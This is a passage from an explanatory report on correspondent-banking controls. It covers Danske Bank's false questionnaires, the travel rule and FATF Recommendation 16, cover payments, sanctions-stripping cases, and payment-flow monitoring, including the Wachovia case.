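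By the summer of 2013, Bank 1 wanted to end the relationship, and Danske approached Bank 3. Danske said it wanted to concentrate its payments with fewer providers and did not mention Bank 1's concerns. A manager at Bank 3 later said that those concerns would have been important to know. Bank 3 would not have found them in a registry of questionnaires, because respondents write the answers about themselves and correspondents do not use the registry to record why they closed an account.

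Bank 3 asked Danske's head office to confirm that the Estonian controls met Danish standards. The request nearly stopped the deal. A Danske employee warned colleagues that the bank could not honestly give the confirmation, because the branch lacked proper monitoring. The head of compliance decided that the bank could give it. In the same email, he noted that the branch did not screen incoming payments for sanctions, but argued that Bank 3's own screening would reject any that breached them. Each bank would have been relying on the other's controls. Danske apparently never sent the written confirmation, but it gave Bank 3 a presentation with the same false assurance, and Bank 3 opened the account in October 2013.

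Two months later, a senior employee in Estonia began reporting suspicious customers and false account documents to head office. Danske's auditors confirmed the main points within weeks, and one of them described the results as a "fire raging". An outside firm then found 17 shortcomings. Danske did not tell Bank 3 about any of this. At a meeting in July 2014, a compliance executive was so reassuring that Bank 3 cancelled a planned visit to Estonia and decided to review a sample of payments instead.

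That December, Bank 3 asked about the branch's audits and regulatory examinations. An employee in Estonia drafted a reply disclosing that internal and outside auditors had found the controls severely deficient. The compliance executive edited the draft to suggest that the problems were small and already fixed, and left out a highly critical report from the Estonian supervisor. The employee in Estonia had also repeated the old false answers on Bank 3's questionnaire that month. Copying last year's form may be easier than writing a misleading account from scratch, so correspondents have reason to ask open questions and request the original documents.

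Danske's head office did not always know the truth about its Estonian branch. In 2013 managers in Estonia discussed how to "camouflage" the non-resident business from their own executives, and a review that year praised the branch's compliance while misdescribing its controls. A senior officer in Copenhagen could have signed a false form that year believing it was true. By February 2014 head office could no longer have believed such a form, but about 40 billion dollars more passed through US banks for non-residents between 2014 and 2016.

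### Whether a better form would have helped

Danske gave these answers before the current Wolfsberg questionnaire existed. That questionnaire appeared almost two years after Danske closed its non-resident business in January 2016. The Justice Department describes the 2013 forms as Bank 3's own and does not mention Wolfsberg. The Wolfsberg Group's older and much shorter questionnaire was in use at the time, so Bank 3 may have borrowed from it, but the case is best read as a test of attestation in general.

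The current form includes some of the right questions for Danske. If the Estonian branch had answered for itself, it would have had to disclose its large share of non-resident customers or lie about it. But if Danske had answered for the whole company, it might truthfully have reported a share below 10 percent, because the branch was a small part of a large bank. The branch's non-resident customers would then have come to light only if Danske had listed the branch as an exception or submitted a separate form for it.

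More precise questions would not have prevented dishonest answers. Bank 3 did ask how the branch monitored transactions, and received a detailed description of a system that didn't exist. The branch's head of anti-money-laundering completed Bank 3's forms in 2013, and would probably have filled in a Wolfsberg form too.

The least honest respondents have the most reason to lie. Suppose a correspondent sends the questionnaire to 100 banks, of which 80 have good controls and 20 have weak ones. If 15 of the weak banks admit it, the correspondent can help them improve or limit what they send. The other 85 banks all give good answers, but five of them are lying. The questionnaire has reduced the share of weak banks among those the correspondent trusts from 20 percent to about 6 percent, which is a real gain for the effort. But the five lying banks are probably the ones most willing to serve criminals,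 and their good answers may earn them less scrutiny.

Stricter correspondents can make this worse. If admitting weak controls means losing the account, a bank that depends on the account has more to gain from lying. Danske understood that the US banks would not keep its Estonian accounts open without satisfactory information, and the non-resident business could not run without dollars. Correspondents might hear about more problems if they gave respondents time to fix the ones they admit to.

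### What the lie eventually cost

False answers did give US prosecutors a case. *Key Takeaways From Danske Bank's Settlement of DOJ and SEC Fraud Charges*, by Bandy, Evangelista and colleagues, explains that prosecutors could not charge Danske under the Bank Secrecy Act, the usual law for failures of this kind, because it had no US branches. But Danske had misled US banks to keep its accounts, and prosecutors could treat that as fraud. Bank fraud also has a ten-year limitation period, which helps when the conduct is old. If the US banks had asked nothing, prosecutors would have found it much harder to bring this charge.

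On 13 December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty To Fraud On U.S. Banks*. After credit for payments to other authorities, Danske owed about $1.2 billion under the sentence, according to Money Laundering News' *Factual Statement Is a Tale of Whistleblowing*, and the court added three years' probation. Bandy and colleagues, who are lawyers, responded to the case by advising other foreign banks to check whether their past statements to US correspondents had been accurate.

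The penalty came too late to protect anyone from these payments. Danske pleaded guilty 14 years after the branch misled Bank 1's visitors, nine years after the branch filled in Bank 3's forms, and almost seven years after the non-resident business closed. A regulator can also hold the deceived bank responsible for its own checks, as New York's regulator did when it penalised Deutsche Bank over its dealings with the branch.

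The prospect of punishment seems to have made Danske more secretive. In 2015, after Bank 2 decided to stop processing the branch's payments, a senior compliance executive wrote that Danske should avoid giving Bank 2 a reason to share its concerns with US regulators. Danske then rerouted payments from Bank 2 to Bank 3, although Bank 3 had asked Danske not to send payments for shell companies.

Prosecution also works best against a bank like Danske, which was large, solvent and based in a country that cooperates with the United States. A small nested bank might have closed, or its owners might have disappeared, long before investigators reached it. It may also have made no statement to the correspondent. If the local bank lies to the regional bank about its customers, and the regional bank repeats the answer in good faith, the New York bank receives a false statement from a bank that believed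 it.

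## Making the sender's identity travel with the payment

The New York bank can learn something about the regional bank from a questionnaire, but nothing about the trading company or its $250,000. The travel rule is meant to fill this gap by requiring information about the sender and recipient to accompany the payment through every bank in the chain. Regulators call the sender the originator and the recipient the beneficiary.

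But the names still reach New York through the regional bank, and a bank that would lie on a form might also alter a payment message, as several large European banks did for years.

### The American rule

In August 1993 the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve proposed that financial institutions keep records of certain transfers. The Treasury also proposed that some of this information travel with the money. The resulting rule (Federal Register, January 1995) covers transfers of $3,000 or more, but FinCEN exempts payments through cash machines and shop card terminals.

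The originator's bank must send the originator's name, address and account number, along with the amount, the date and the identity of the beneficiary's bank. It must include the beneficiary's name, address and account number only if it has received them, so a payment can comply without naming the beneficiary.

A bank in the middle must pass on the required information it receives, but according to FinCEN's *Funds Travel Regulations*, it has no general duty to retrieve what an earlier bank left out. If the trading company's name were missing when the payment reached New York, the New York bank could forward the payment without breaking this rule, although it might still violate sanctions law.

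The companion record-keeping rule, reproduced in the eCFR's *Records to be made and retained by banks*, applies to bank offices within the United States. American rules of this kind cannot make a local bank abroad collect the right information, because that depends on its own country's law.

In October 2020, the Federal Reserve and FinCEN proposed lowering the threshold for international transfers to $250 (RegReport, *Proposal would amend recordkeeping, travel rules under BSA, lowering international transaction base*, 2020). In August 2025, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) still gave the US threshold as $3,000.

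### Recommendation 16, Europe and crypto-assets

FATF's version of the travel rule began as a special recommendation on terrorist financing and became Recommendation 16 in 2012. Countries may require less information to accompany payments below a threshold of up to 1,000 dollars or euros. FATF agreed a substantial revision in June 2025, and countries have until the end of 2030 to put it into effect.

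The European Union implements the earlier version through its Transfer of Funds Regulation, which covers ordinary payments and certain crypto-assets. FATF's *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation*, published in June 2026, treats the European Economic Area as a single country for this purpose, so a payment from Lisbon to Tallinn counts as domestic. FATF lets a domestic payment carry only the originator's account number or a transaction reference, provided that the first bank can supply the other details within three business days of a request.

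A crypto-asset transfer on a blockchain typically records wallet addresses and an amount, with no place for a customer's name. FATF allows the firms that handle these transfers to send the names to each other separately, through a secure channel. It treats a wallet address as equivalent to an account number. It also wants countries to treat every crypto transfer as cross-border, even when both parties are in the same country, so these firms cannot use the lighter domestic rules.

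Some payments start as ordinary money and are converted to crypto-assets on the way. Under FATF's draft guidance, the conversion doesn't start a new payment chain unless the originator gives a new instruction, so the names must stay with the payment.

### What must travel, and what happens when it doesn't

The table compares the American rule with FATF's revised standard for cross-border payments.

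| Information | US rule, $3,000 or more | FATF, below the threshold | FATF, at or above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originator's name and account number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Originator's address | Yes | No | Yes; country and town are enough if there is no standard postal address |
| Originator's date of birth | No | No | Yes, for a person; the year is enough if the full date is unavailable |
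| Beneficiary's name and account number | If received | Yes | Yes |
| Beneficiary's address | If received | No | Country and town |
| Official identifier for a company | For the beneficiary, if received | No | For either party, if one exists |

In FATF's scheme, a payment made without an account can carry a transaction reference instead of an account number. The first bank must verify the originator's details for payments at or above the threshold, and for smaller payments only if it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing.

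Each bank has different duties when information is missing. In the running example, the local bank must not send the payment until it has all the required information. If the trading company gives a supplier's name but no account number or town, the local bank should hold the payment and ask for the missing details, and it should not send the payment if the company cannot provide them.

The regional bank and the New York bank must forward all the required information unaltered and take reasonable measures to spot gaps. Their software can look for empty fields as payments arrive, or their staff can check samples afterwards. Each bank also needs a policy for deciding whether to execute, suspend or reject an incomplete payment. FATF suggests that a bank might let a payment through if an old system has cut off part of a long name, hold it if asking the previous bank could resolve the problem,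 and reject it if the same institution keeps leaving information out without a good reason.

The supplier's bank must also check for missing information and decide what to do if it finds any. It must verify the supplier's identity for a cross-border payment at or above the threshold, unless it has already done so.

FATF does not want banks to reject every incomplete payment automatically, because it worries that this would exclude people who have no formal address or birth certificate. The concern is reasonable, but the policy leaves much discretion to the banks in the middle, which earn fees by letting payments through and know least about the people involved.

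### Cover payments

For many years, a bank could include complete information in its customer's instruction and still give the bank in New York no names. It could do this openly by using a cover payment, in which the customer's instruction and the settlement between banks travel separately.

The Global Treasurer's *SWIFT Message MT202 COV* (2009) gives an example in which a Mr Big asks his bank in Brussels to pay $10,500 to a Mr Small, who has an account in London. The Brussels bank sends the instruction straight to the London bank. In a separate message, it orders its correspondent in New York to pay $10,500 into the London bank's account at another New York bank. This payment "covers" what the London bank owes Mr Small.

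The alternative is a serial payment, in which one message passes from bank to bank along with the money, as in the running example, so every bank receives the customer's details. The Basel Committee's *Due diligence and transparency regarding cover payment messages* (2009) explains that banks used the cover method mostly to save money and avoid delays caused by time differences. With a cover payment, the London bank could credit Mr Small before the dollars arrived, if it trusted the Brussels bank to send them.

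The direct message to London used a SWIFT format called MT 103. The order to New York used MT 202, a format for transfers between banks, which carried no information about the customers. SWIFT was due to introduce a version for cover payments, MT 202 COV, in November 2009. The table shows the example in simplified form.

| Message field | Brussels to London, MT 103 | Brussels to New York, old MT 202 | Brussels to New York, MT 202 COV |
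|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $10,500 | $10,500 | $10,500 |
| Bank sending the money | Brussels bank | Brussels bank | Brussels bank |
| Bank receiving the money | London bank | London bank | London bank |
| Originator | Mr Big | Not included | Mr Big |
| Beneficiary | Mr Small | Not included | Mr Small |

With the old format, the New York correspondent saw only one bank paying another, so it could not screen Mr Big or Mr Small, or tell whether the money belonged to a customer. The Brussels and London banks could screen both men, but against Belgian and British lists, which might omit someone on the American list.

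The Wolfsberg Group and the Clearing House Association, a group of American banks, pressed for the change, and the Basel Committee supported it. SWIFT made the originator and beneficiary fields compulsory, so its system would reject a cover message that left either blank. American supervisors endorsed the committee's paper in their own guidance, according to the OCC's *Cover Payments Guidance* (2009). Finextra's *BIS releases new cover payments guidelines* reported that new rules for cover payments over Fedwire and CHIPS were not due until late 2010.

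Once the New York bank can read the names, it has to screen them. Under the committee's guidance, it may rely on its respondent's screening where the law allows, but it remains responsible if the respondent misses someone.

The new format closed a gap that honest banks had used for convenience, but it could do less to stop dishonest ones. SWIFT can reject an empty field, but a bank can fill the field with something meaningless, and the Basel Committee left it to the correspondent to look for this after processing the payment. A bank can also keep using the plain MT 202 and let its correspondent assume that the money is the bank's own, even though the committee's guidance forbids choosing a format to avoid detection.

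A similar gap exists today for net settlement, in which two institutions add up what their customers owe each other and transfer only the difference. FATF requires customers' names to accompany each underlying payment but not the settlement. It warns supervisors that institutions could misuse this exception to move money for customers. But it doesn't expect a bank in the middle to break the net figure down into the underlying payments, so the New York bank would have to trust that a transfer labeled as net settlement is one.

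### The banks that removed the names

Stripping means removing or leaving out information that would identify a party to a payment, and staff at Lloyds used the term themselves. Prosecutors brought the main cases mostly under US sanctions law. The cases are still the best public evidence of how the safeguard can fail, because in each one a bank defeated American screening by altering what the American banks could read.

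| Bank | Agreement announced | Period of conduct | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyds | January 2009 | 1995 to January 2007 | $350 million |
| Credit Suisse | December 2009 | 1995 to 2006 | $536 million |
| ABN AMRO | May 2010 | 1995 to 2005 | $500 million |
| BNP Paribas | June 2014 | 2004 to 2012 | $8.97 billion |

Lloyds staff in Britain and Dubai removed customer names, bank names and addresses from payments that involved Iran, Sudan and other sanctioned countries. According to the Department of Justice's *Lloyds TSB Bank Plc Agrees to Forfeit $350 Million* (2009), this let more than $350 million pass through US correspondents that might otherwise have blocked or rejected the payments.

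Credit Suisse went further and trained its Iranian clients to write payment messages that would not trigger American filters, according to the Department of Justice's *Credit Suisse Agrees to Forfeit $536 Million*. The bank promised them that an employee would check each message by hand before sending it, and staff removed any identifying details that clients had included. The payments included 88 for people or organisations that the US government had individually sanctioned.

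ABN AMRO made the practice routine. It diverted payments from sanctioned countries to staff who amended the text, and its payment manuals included instructions for handling them. According to the Department of Justice's *Former ABN Amro Bank N.V. Agrees to Forfeit $500 Million* (2010), the bank used similar methods for dollar cheques and letters of credit. The settlement also covered weak controls at its New York branch, which handled more than $3.2 billion in dealings involving shell companies and high-risk foreign institutions. The bank had already agreed to pay American regulators $80 million in penalties over its compliance.

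These alterations went unnoticed largely because a screening filter can match only the words in a message, so one without the sanctioned party's name passes like an innocent customer's. The senders were also large, established banks from countries with serious supervisors. A correspondent that judged payments mainly by the respondent's standing would have had little reason to examine them more closely.

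The same cases are evidence that screening worked when the names were present. ABN AMRO and its sanctioned clients discussed the likelihood that US filters would stop unaltered messages, and the banks probably would not have put so much effort into removing names if nobody had been checking them.

### When other banks stood in between

BNP Paribas combined stripping with a form of nesting. The Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion* describes a network of "satellite banks" that disguised the involvement of both BNP and its Sudanese clients. In August 2005 a senior compliance officer warned colleagues that nine Arab banks held accounts with BNP only to clear dollars for Sudanese banks. The officer recognised that this was a way around the US embargo. BNP continued the business and moved about $6.4 billion for Sudanese clients between July 2006 and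 June 2007.

An American bank in such a chain could examine its own respondent and screen the name of the bank behind it without finding a problem, because the Sudanese bank was one step further back. BNP also told other banks not to mention sanctioned clients in payments through the United States, so the payment message did not reveal the Sudanese bank's involvement either.

BNP handled about another $1.7 billion for Cuban clients. In 2006, after some of these payments were blocked in the United States, BNP removed the Cuban references and sent the money again. Blocking a payment protected the American bank from that message, but the respondent also learned which words had triggered the block.

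BNP pleaded guilty, and a federal judge accepted the plea agreement in July 2014. The Manhattan district attorney, Cyrus Vance, said the case was the seventh major sanctions case against a large international bank that his office had resolved since 2009, and that the forfeitures totaled about $12 billion. Barclays settled a similar case for $298 million, and ING settled one for $619 million.

Vance also said that the cases had changed how all banks do business. A penalty of nearly $9 billion may have had that effect, but BNP's conduct is a reason for caution. The first large settlements came in 2009, and the new cover format was due that November. BNP still continued its Iranian business into 2012, nearly two years after it had begun an internal investigation and promised to cooperate with the government.

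### The 2025 revision

FATF revised Recommendation 16 mainly because different kinds of companies now handle payments. When FATF adopted the recommendation in 2012, it had in mind a bank that held the customer's account and sent the money. Today a customer may instruct a payment company that draws the money from an account elsewhere, or that collects it in one country and pays it out from its own funds in another. Each leg of such a payment can look domestic, so the sender's and recipient's names may never cross the border.

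The new standard treats a payment as a single chain, from the institution that receives the customer's instruction to the one that credits or pays the beneficiary. If the first institution has no ongoing account relationship with the customer, the message must also identify the account and institution the money came from. An investigator then knows which institution has the customer's file.

The message must also make clear which institutions hold the originator's and beneficiary's accounts, and in which countries. This requirement is partly aimed at virtual account numbers, which redirect payments to another account. Businesses have good reasons to use them, such as giving each buyer a different number to match payments with invoices. But a virtual number may begin with one country's code while the real account is in another, and other banks usually cannot tell. FATF suggests that the institution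 issuing the numbers identify their users and monitor each number separately.

In the running example, a message that met this requirement would identify the local bank as the bank that holds the company's account. The regional bank could not present the company as its own customer without breaking the standard. The New York bank might then discover nested banks from individual payments, even if nobody had given it a list.

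Another change requires the beneficiary's institution to guard against payments to the wrong person when a cross-border payment is at or above the threshold. The institution can compare the name and account number in each message with its records, watch accounts for anomalies, or join a system that checks the details before payment. FATF (2025) presents these measures as protection against fraud and error. They may well help a customer who has been given a false account number by a fraudster, but they do little to establish who sent the money.

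FATF normally expects changes to its standards to take effect at once, according to CGAP's *The FATF's Revised Travel Rule*. FATF allowed more than five years for this change because payment systems need new software as well as new rules. In October 2025 it published the method it will use to assess countries' compliance.

The guidance is less settled. FATF's draft is not binding and was open for comment until 21 August (FATF, 2026). Febelfin (2026), which represents Belgian banks, asked FATF to distinguish more clearly between duties a bank can perform by itself and results that depend on payment systems or the availability of data. The request is fair, because a bank can promise to forward everything it receives but cannot fix the only available domestic system if that system cuts an address in half. During the transition, FATF allows banks to use systems that cannot carry all the data,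 provided the banks can supply the missing details on request.

### What structured messages add

Much of the revision depends on ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages that payment systems are adopting in place of older formats. Its main advantage is that it puts information that banks often ran together in free text into separate fields. A filter that reads "14 Havana Road, Leeds" as one line may raise a false alert about Cuba. If the street, town and country have their own fields, the filter can identify Havana as part of a British street name. Separate fields also make it easier for software to detect a missing country.

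ISO 20022 messages can also distinguish an account's holder from the party using it through that holder. Suppose the trading company pays through a payment firm that keeps all its clients' money in one bank account. The message can name the firm as the debtor, ISO's term for the originator, and the company as the "ultimate debtor". Without the extra field, the New York bank might see only the payment firm.

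The standard includes a format for requests for information, so a correspondent can ask for a missing address in a form the respondent's computers can read. It also has a field for the Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for companies that is recorded in a public register. Two companies called Global Trading Ltd may be hard to tell apart by name, but they will have different codes if both have registered.

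The present ISO format combines date and place of birth, while FATF wants only the date, so the format will have to change. Converting a message between ISO 20022 and an older format can also lose information. FATF therefore requires structure only "to the extent possible", partly to avoid driving out small money-transfer networks that use simpler messages.

A structured message is easier to read and check for gaps, but it does not ensure that the first bank entered the right person as the sender.

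### The privacy objection

Once countries adopt the revised standard, a worker who sends $1,500 home from abroad will disclose their name, address, account number and date of birth to every bank that receives the full message. The worker does not choose the intermediary banks and may never learn which ones were involved. Some may be in countries with weak privacy laws. The first and last institutions must keep their records for at least five years, and a thief who obtained them could do more with these details together than with any one alone.

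In 2009 the Basel Committee said that sending customer data to third parties to carry out a transaction should raise no specific concerns, since this was not unique to cover payments. But New York banks had been settling cover payments for years without customers' names. The bank in London needed Mr Small's name to pay him, while the bank in New York needed it only to screen and monitor the payment. Whether screening justifies the disclosure depends on how much good it does.

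In its 2026 draft, FATF pays more attention to privacy and advises banks to send only the required data, use it only to fight financial crime, and keep a log of what they sent and to whom. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to data that banks process under the Transfer of Funds Regulation. Some countries restrict the export of personal data, so FATF wants governments to state in law that sending this data abroad serves the public interest, which can qualify it for an exception.

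Supporters of the rule can also point out that more data sometimes protects the customer. A name alone is often not enough to clear up a false match. If a worker shares a name with someone on a sanctions list, a date of birth may get the payment released.

A less intrusive design would leave the details with the first bank, which would supply them on request. FATF already accepts this for domestic payments. It works well enough for investigators, who usually get involved after the payment. It is much less useful to the New York bank, which must block a sanctioned person's money before it moves and so would have to ask about every payment.

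The EU's Instant Payments Regulation avoids part of this problem by requiring banks to check their own customers against EU sanctions lists at least once a day, instead of screening each instant payment. This can work because the banks at both ends use the same lists and are bound by the same law. The New York bank cannot assume that a local bank abroad checks its customers against American lists, or that anyone would punish that bank for failing to.

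As a compromise, the operators of some payment systems store the customer's details and the message carries only a reference to them. FATF (2026) asked respondents how banks could meet their screening and monitoring duties under this arrangement. If the New York bank could look up the names instantly, it could screen them without keeping a copy. There would be fewer copies to steal, but the central store would be an obvious target, and somebody would have to decide which banks and governments could search it.

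### What the New York bank still cannot verify

Even when a message is complete, the New York bank relies solely on the local bank for the trading company's name. The local bank must verify the name, but for an existing customer it may use the file it already has, and none of the later banks repeats the check. The local bank does not have to verify the supplier's details, because the supplier's own bank is responsible for that. If the local bank is corrupt or careless, the New York bank can receive a message that has every field filled in but names the wrong person in one of them.

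An accurate name may also belong to someone other than the real owner of the money. The required data includes a company's name, address and official identifier but not its beneficial owners. One of BNP's clients was a petroleum company in Dubai that was in effect a front for an Iranian one. An American filter could miss the connection even if the payment carried the Dubai company's name. The identifier might have helped a correspondent find the company in a register, but the register would have exposed the Iranian firm only if it listed the company's real owners.

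The New York bank also cannot tell whether the regional bank altered the message. FATF forbids such changes, but the New York bank never sees what the local bank originally wrote. It could ask for the original, but the request would normally go through the regional bank, the one under suspicion. A record signed by the local bank could reveal a change, but the travel rule does not require such a record.

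The requirement to identify the company's bank has the same weakness, because the regional bank could replace the local bank's name with its own. The New York bank might then have to rely only on the pattern of payments through the account.

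## Judging a bank by its payment flows

Even if the regional bank lies on its questionnaire and puts its own name in place of the local bank's, it cannot easily disguise how much money it sends, how often, or to which banks. The New York bank makes those payments itself and records them in its ledger. Payment-flow monitoring means searching that record for suspicious patterns without knowing who is behind the payments. FATF presents it as a correspondent's alternative to due diligence on each of its respondent's customers.

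### From a forecast to an alert

The New York bank needs to know what payments to expect before it can notice unusual ones. FATF's guidance directs it to find out which kinds of customer the regional bank will serve through the account, how many payments those customers will make, how much the payments will be worth, and which of the customers the regional bank considers high risk. The New York bank can then compare the account's actual payments with this profile.

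| | Regional bank's forecast | What New York saw in April |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $20 million a month | $35 million |
| Countries | The home country and its main trading partners | Many payments for customers in a neighbouring state |
| Counterparties | US suppliers of food and machine parts | Eleven new companies in unrelated trades |
| Formats | Customer payments that name both parties | Many more bank-to-bank transfers, which name no customers |

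Most banks make this comparison with fixed rules, such as an alert whenever the value of a month's payments exceeds the forecast by half. They can also watch riskier accounts more closely. FATF suggests monitoring these in real time, and wants correspondents to consider whether the respondent has failed to answer earlier questions.

The flow can also show how good the respondent's controls are. If 3 percent of the regional bank's messages lack an address, compared with 0.2 percent at similar banks, the New York bank can tell that the regional bank checks its messages poorly, whoever its customers are.

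### Signs of an undisclosed nested bank

A careful correspondent would also suspect nesting from the April figures, because they show both signs that FFIEC gives, an unfamiliar country and unexpectedly heavy traffic. FFIEC also suggests following up payments that involve customers, industries or products outside the respondent's usual market. The consultancy Grant Thornton lists new currencies as another sign.

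All of these signs have innocent explanations. The regional bank may have opened a branch across the border, or another correspondent may have closed the regional bank's account, sending payments through New York that the New York bank had never handled. Most of the signs also appear only when payment patterns change. If the regional bank was already handling the local bank's payments when it opened the New York account, and included them in its forecast, the volume would look normal from the start.

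### Asking the respondent, and judging the reply

When software raises an alert, the New York bank's staff first look at the payment and the account's history. If they cannot explain the payment, they send the regional bank a request for information. Besides basic questions about the customer's history, owners and funds, FATF suggests asking whether the regional bank rates the customer high risk, whether the customer's past transactions match the regional bank's file, and whether the customer's account is still open. The New York bank can also ask where the parties to the payment are, how they are related, whether a third party is involved, and what goods or services the money pays for.

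FATF does not expect a correspondent to ask all of these questions every time. It wants the request to concern the payment that caused the alert, so that the request does not turn into due diligence on the customer.

Suppose the New York bank asks about the trading company's 250,000 dollars. A reply of "normal business activity" gives it nothing to check, but with an invoice, a shipping document and the owners' names, it can look up the ship and search for the owners in a company register. Forged papers may still get through, but forging them takes some effort and leaves evidence for a prosecutor.

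FATF says a late or thin reply may raise concerns that the respondent cannot manage its risks. Such a reply can lead the correspondent to report the matter to the government and reassess the whole relationship. Grant Thornton goes further and says that failing to give clear, timely information about nested activity often indicates intentional concealment. Repeated silence is better evidence of concealment than a single slow reply, but Grant Thornton's claim seems too strong for a nested payment, since the regional bank has to get its answer from the local bank and privacy law may prevent either from passing it on.

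If the answers don't settle the matter, the New York bank can restrict the account before it considers closing it. FATF wants the New York bank to tell the regional bank's senior management what has to change, and requires it to end the relationship only when it cannot manage the risk. The New York bank should also adjust its monitoring to catch similar payments.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Few payments involve laundering, so even a fairly good filter flags mostly lawful ones. Suppose an account carries 1,000,000 payments, 0.1 percent of them illicit, and the filter flags 60 percent of the illicit payments and 2 percent of the rest.

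| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Lawful | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,580 | 979,420 | 1,000,000 |

Only 600 of the 20,580 alerts are correct, or about 2.9 percent. If *p* is the illicit share of payments, and the filter flags a share *d* of illicit payments and a share *f* of lawful ones, the proportion of correct alerts is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Because *p* is so small, this proportion depends heavily on *f*. Raising *d* from 60 to 90 percent would increase it to only 4.3 percent, whereas halving *f* would increase it to 5.7 percent. For half the alerts to be correct, the filter could flag no more than about 0.06 percent of lawful payments.

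The filter is still useful, because a flagged payment is about 29 times as likely to be illicit as one picked at random. But at half an hour each, the alerts would take more than 10,000 hours to review, and the filter would miss 400 illicit payments. Real systems may also produce mostly false alarms. *Project Hertha*, a study by the Bank of England and the BIS Innovation Hub, a central-bank technology group, cites reports that false alarms make up as much as 95 percent of some banks' alerts.

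The example treats each payment separately, which somewhat understates how well monitoring can work. A launderer usually sends many payments, so the bank gets several chances to notice, and a pattern across 50 payments may reveal much more than any one of them.

### Several banks in one account

Nesting makes those patterns harder to see. Suppose the regional bank's forecast of $20 million a month covers ten local banks that send about $2 million each, and each bank's monthly total has a standard deviation of $300,000. One local bank then takes on a criminal client, and its traffic doubles to $4 million.

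If that bank had its own account in New York, the extra $2 million would be nearly seven times its usual variation, and almost any rule would catch it. In the shared account, the ten banks' monthly fluctuations partly cancel out. If they vary independently, the total typically varies by $300,000 times the square root of ten, or about $950,000. The extra $2 million is about twice that, and it raises the account's total by 10 percent. With 40 such banks in the account, it would be about the size of an ordinary monthly fluctuation. If another local bank had a slow month, the total might not rise at all.

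Mixing the local banks' payments also makes the profile less specific. One local bank may trade with Turkey and another with Brazil, so the New York bank has to accept payments to both countries as normal, even when the first bank suddenly starts paying Brazil. A launderer can also divide its business among three local banks and look like three small customers.

FATF suggests that a correspondent consider separate accounts for nested relationships. The New York bank could then give each local bank, or each group of similar ones, its own profile. It could do much the same within a single account by sorting payments by the local bank named in each message, if the regional bank leaves the names in. Otherwise, the New York bank can't see each local bank's traffic separately and has to rely on the regional bank to notice the change.

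### Wachovia and the Mexican exchange houses

The best-documented failure of this kind of monitoring involved casas de cambio, Mexican businesses that change currency and transfer money but are not banks. Thirteen of them held correspondent accounts at Wachovia, a large American bank. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010), Wachovia processed more than 2.1 million wire transfers for them, worth nearly $374 billion, between May 2004 and May 2007.

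In June 2005, American agencies began tracing transfers that had paid for aircraft in the United States, which led them to the accounts, according to *United States of America v. Wachovia Bank*, a case summary from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. Traffickers used the aircraft to carry drugs, and the authorities seized more than 20,000 kilograms of cocaine from the planes. Almost $13 million of the purchase money had passed through Wachovia's correspondent accounts.

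American regulators and drug investigators had been warning banks since the mid-1990s that casas de cambio carried a significant laundering risk, according to American Banker's *Wachovia Under Scrutiny in Latin Drug-Money Probe*. FinCEN and the Drug Enforcement Administration repeated the warning in 2006. Wachovia itself rated some foreign money transmitters "high risk" or "very high risk" but did not monitor them accordingly.

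FinCEN found problems at every stage of Wachovia's monitoring. The bank's files on foreign correspondents had gaps and errors in basic information, including what activity to expect. Its software monitored each correspondent as a whole and could not readily pick out suspicious individual payments. Wachovia also adjusted the software to keep alerts on foreign banks at about 300 a month, the number its staff could handle, although these customers sent more than six million wires a month. An average alert covered 1,400 transactions, and some covered 30,000. Even if staff had read every line, 300 average alerts would have covered only about 7 percent of a month's wires. After Wachovia removed the cap in April 2009, monthly alerts sometimes exceeded 500.

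The software missed some traffic altogether. Wachovia let foreign customers deposit cheques by sending digital images, but did not write the code to include these in its specialised cheque monitoring. About six million cheques went through without adequate monitoring. FinCEN put their value at nearly $47 billion, while the *Consent Order* (2010) from the OCC, Wachovia's supervisor, put it at about $41 billion.

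The case also involved nesting. The exchange houses served smaller exchange businesses and money remitters, which reached the United States through the exchange houses' accounts. FinCEN found evidence of this in Wachovia's customer files, but Wachovia had not reviewed the smaller businesses' transactions. Other clear signs, according to UNODC, were that the exchange houses sent far more than they had told Wachovia to expect and that some of their traveller's cheques had consecutive numbers and unusual markings.

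US banks must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect that it involves criminal money. They must also report one of that size if it has no apparent lawful purpose or doesn't fit the customer, and they can find no reasonable explanation for it. The report is usually due within 30 days after the bank detects the facts, or 60 if it has no suspect. When Wachovia reviewed the 13 customers' past activity, it filed more than 4,200 reports, many of them late, on over $8 billion of potentially suspicious transactions. Investigators identified at least $110 million as drug money.

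In March 2010 Wachovia agreed to forfeit $110 million and pay a $50 million fine. It neither admitted nor denied the regulators' findings. Prosecutors deferred a charge of failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. They would drop it after a year if Wachovia met the conditions, according to InvestmentNews' *Wachovia will pay $160M to settle 'historic' money laundering case*. The OCC ordered the bank to base its software settings on an analysis of risk rather than on staff numbers.

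The cap on alerts was a bad decision, but the high share of false alarms helps explain it. A bank whose staff spend nearly all their time clearing innocent payments will be tempted to ask for fewer alerts, and a lower number looks like an improvement if nobody checks what the software has stopped flagging. Because Wachovia did so little of the monitoring it was supposed to do, its case is weak evidence of how well a diligent bank would have done. Wachovia could have spotted several of the warning signs without advanced software. Comparing the exchange houses' own forecasts with their traffic would have given it enough reason to start asking questions.

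### Networks, pooled data and machine learning

Many banks still monitor payments much as Wachovia did, though presumably with fewer gaps. According to *BlazingAML* (2026), financial institutions rely mainly on rules, which produce many false alarms. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance technology, describes replacing rules with machine learning as more an aspiration than a reality.

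Network analysis is one of the more promising alternatives. A typical rule examines a payment or an account, whereas network analysis treats accounts as points and payments as lines between them, then searches for patterns. For example, one account might send money to 20 others, which all forward it to a single account a week later. Each of the 40 payments may look ordinary, but few lawful businesses would need to send money that way. However, *AMLgentex* (2025) points out that each institution can observe only its own internal network, so a single bank may never see the whole pattern.

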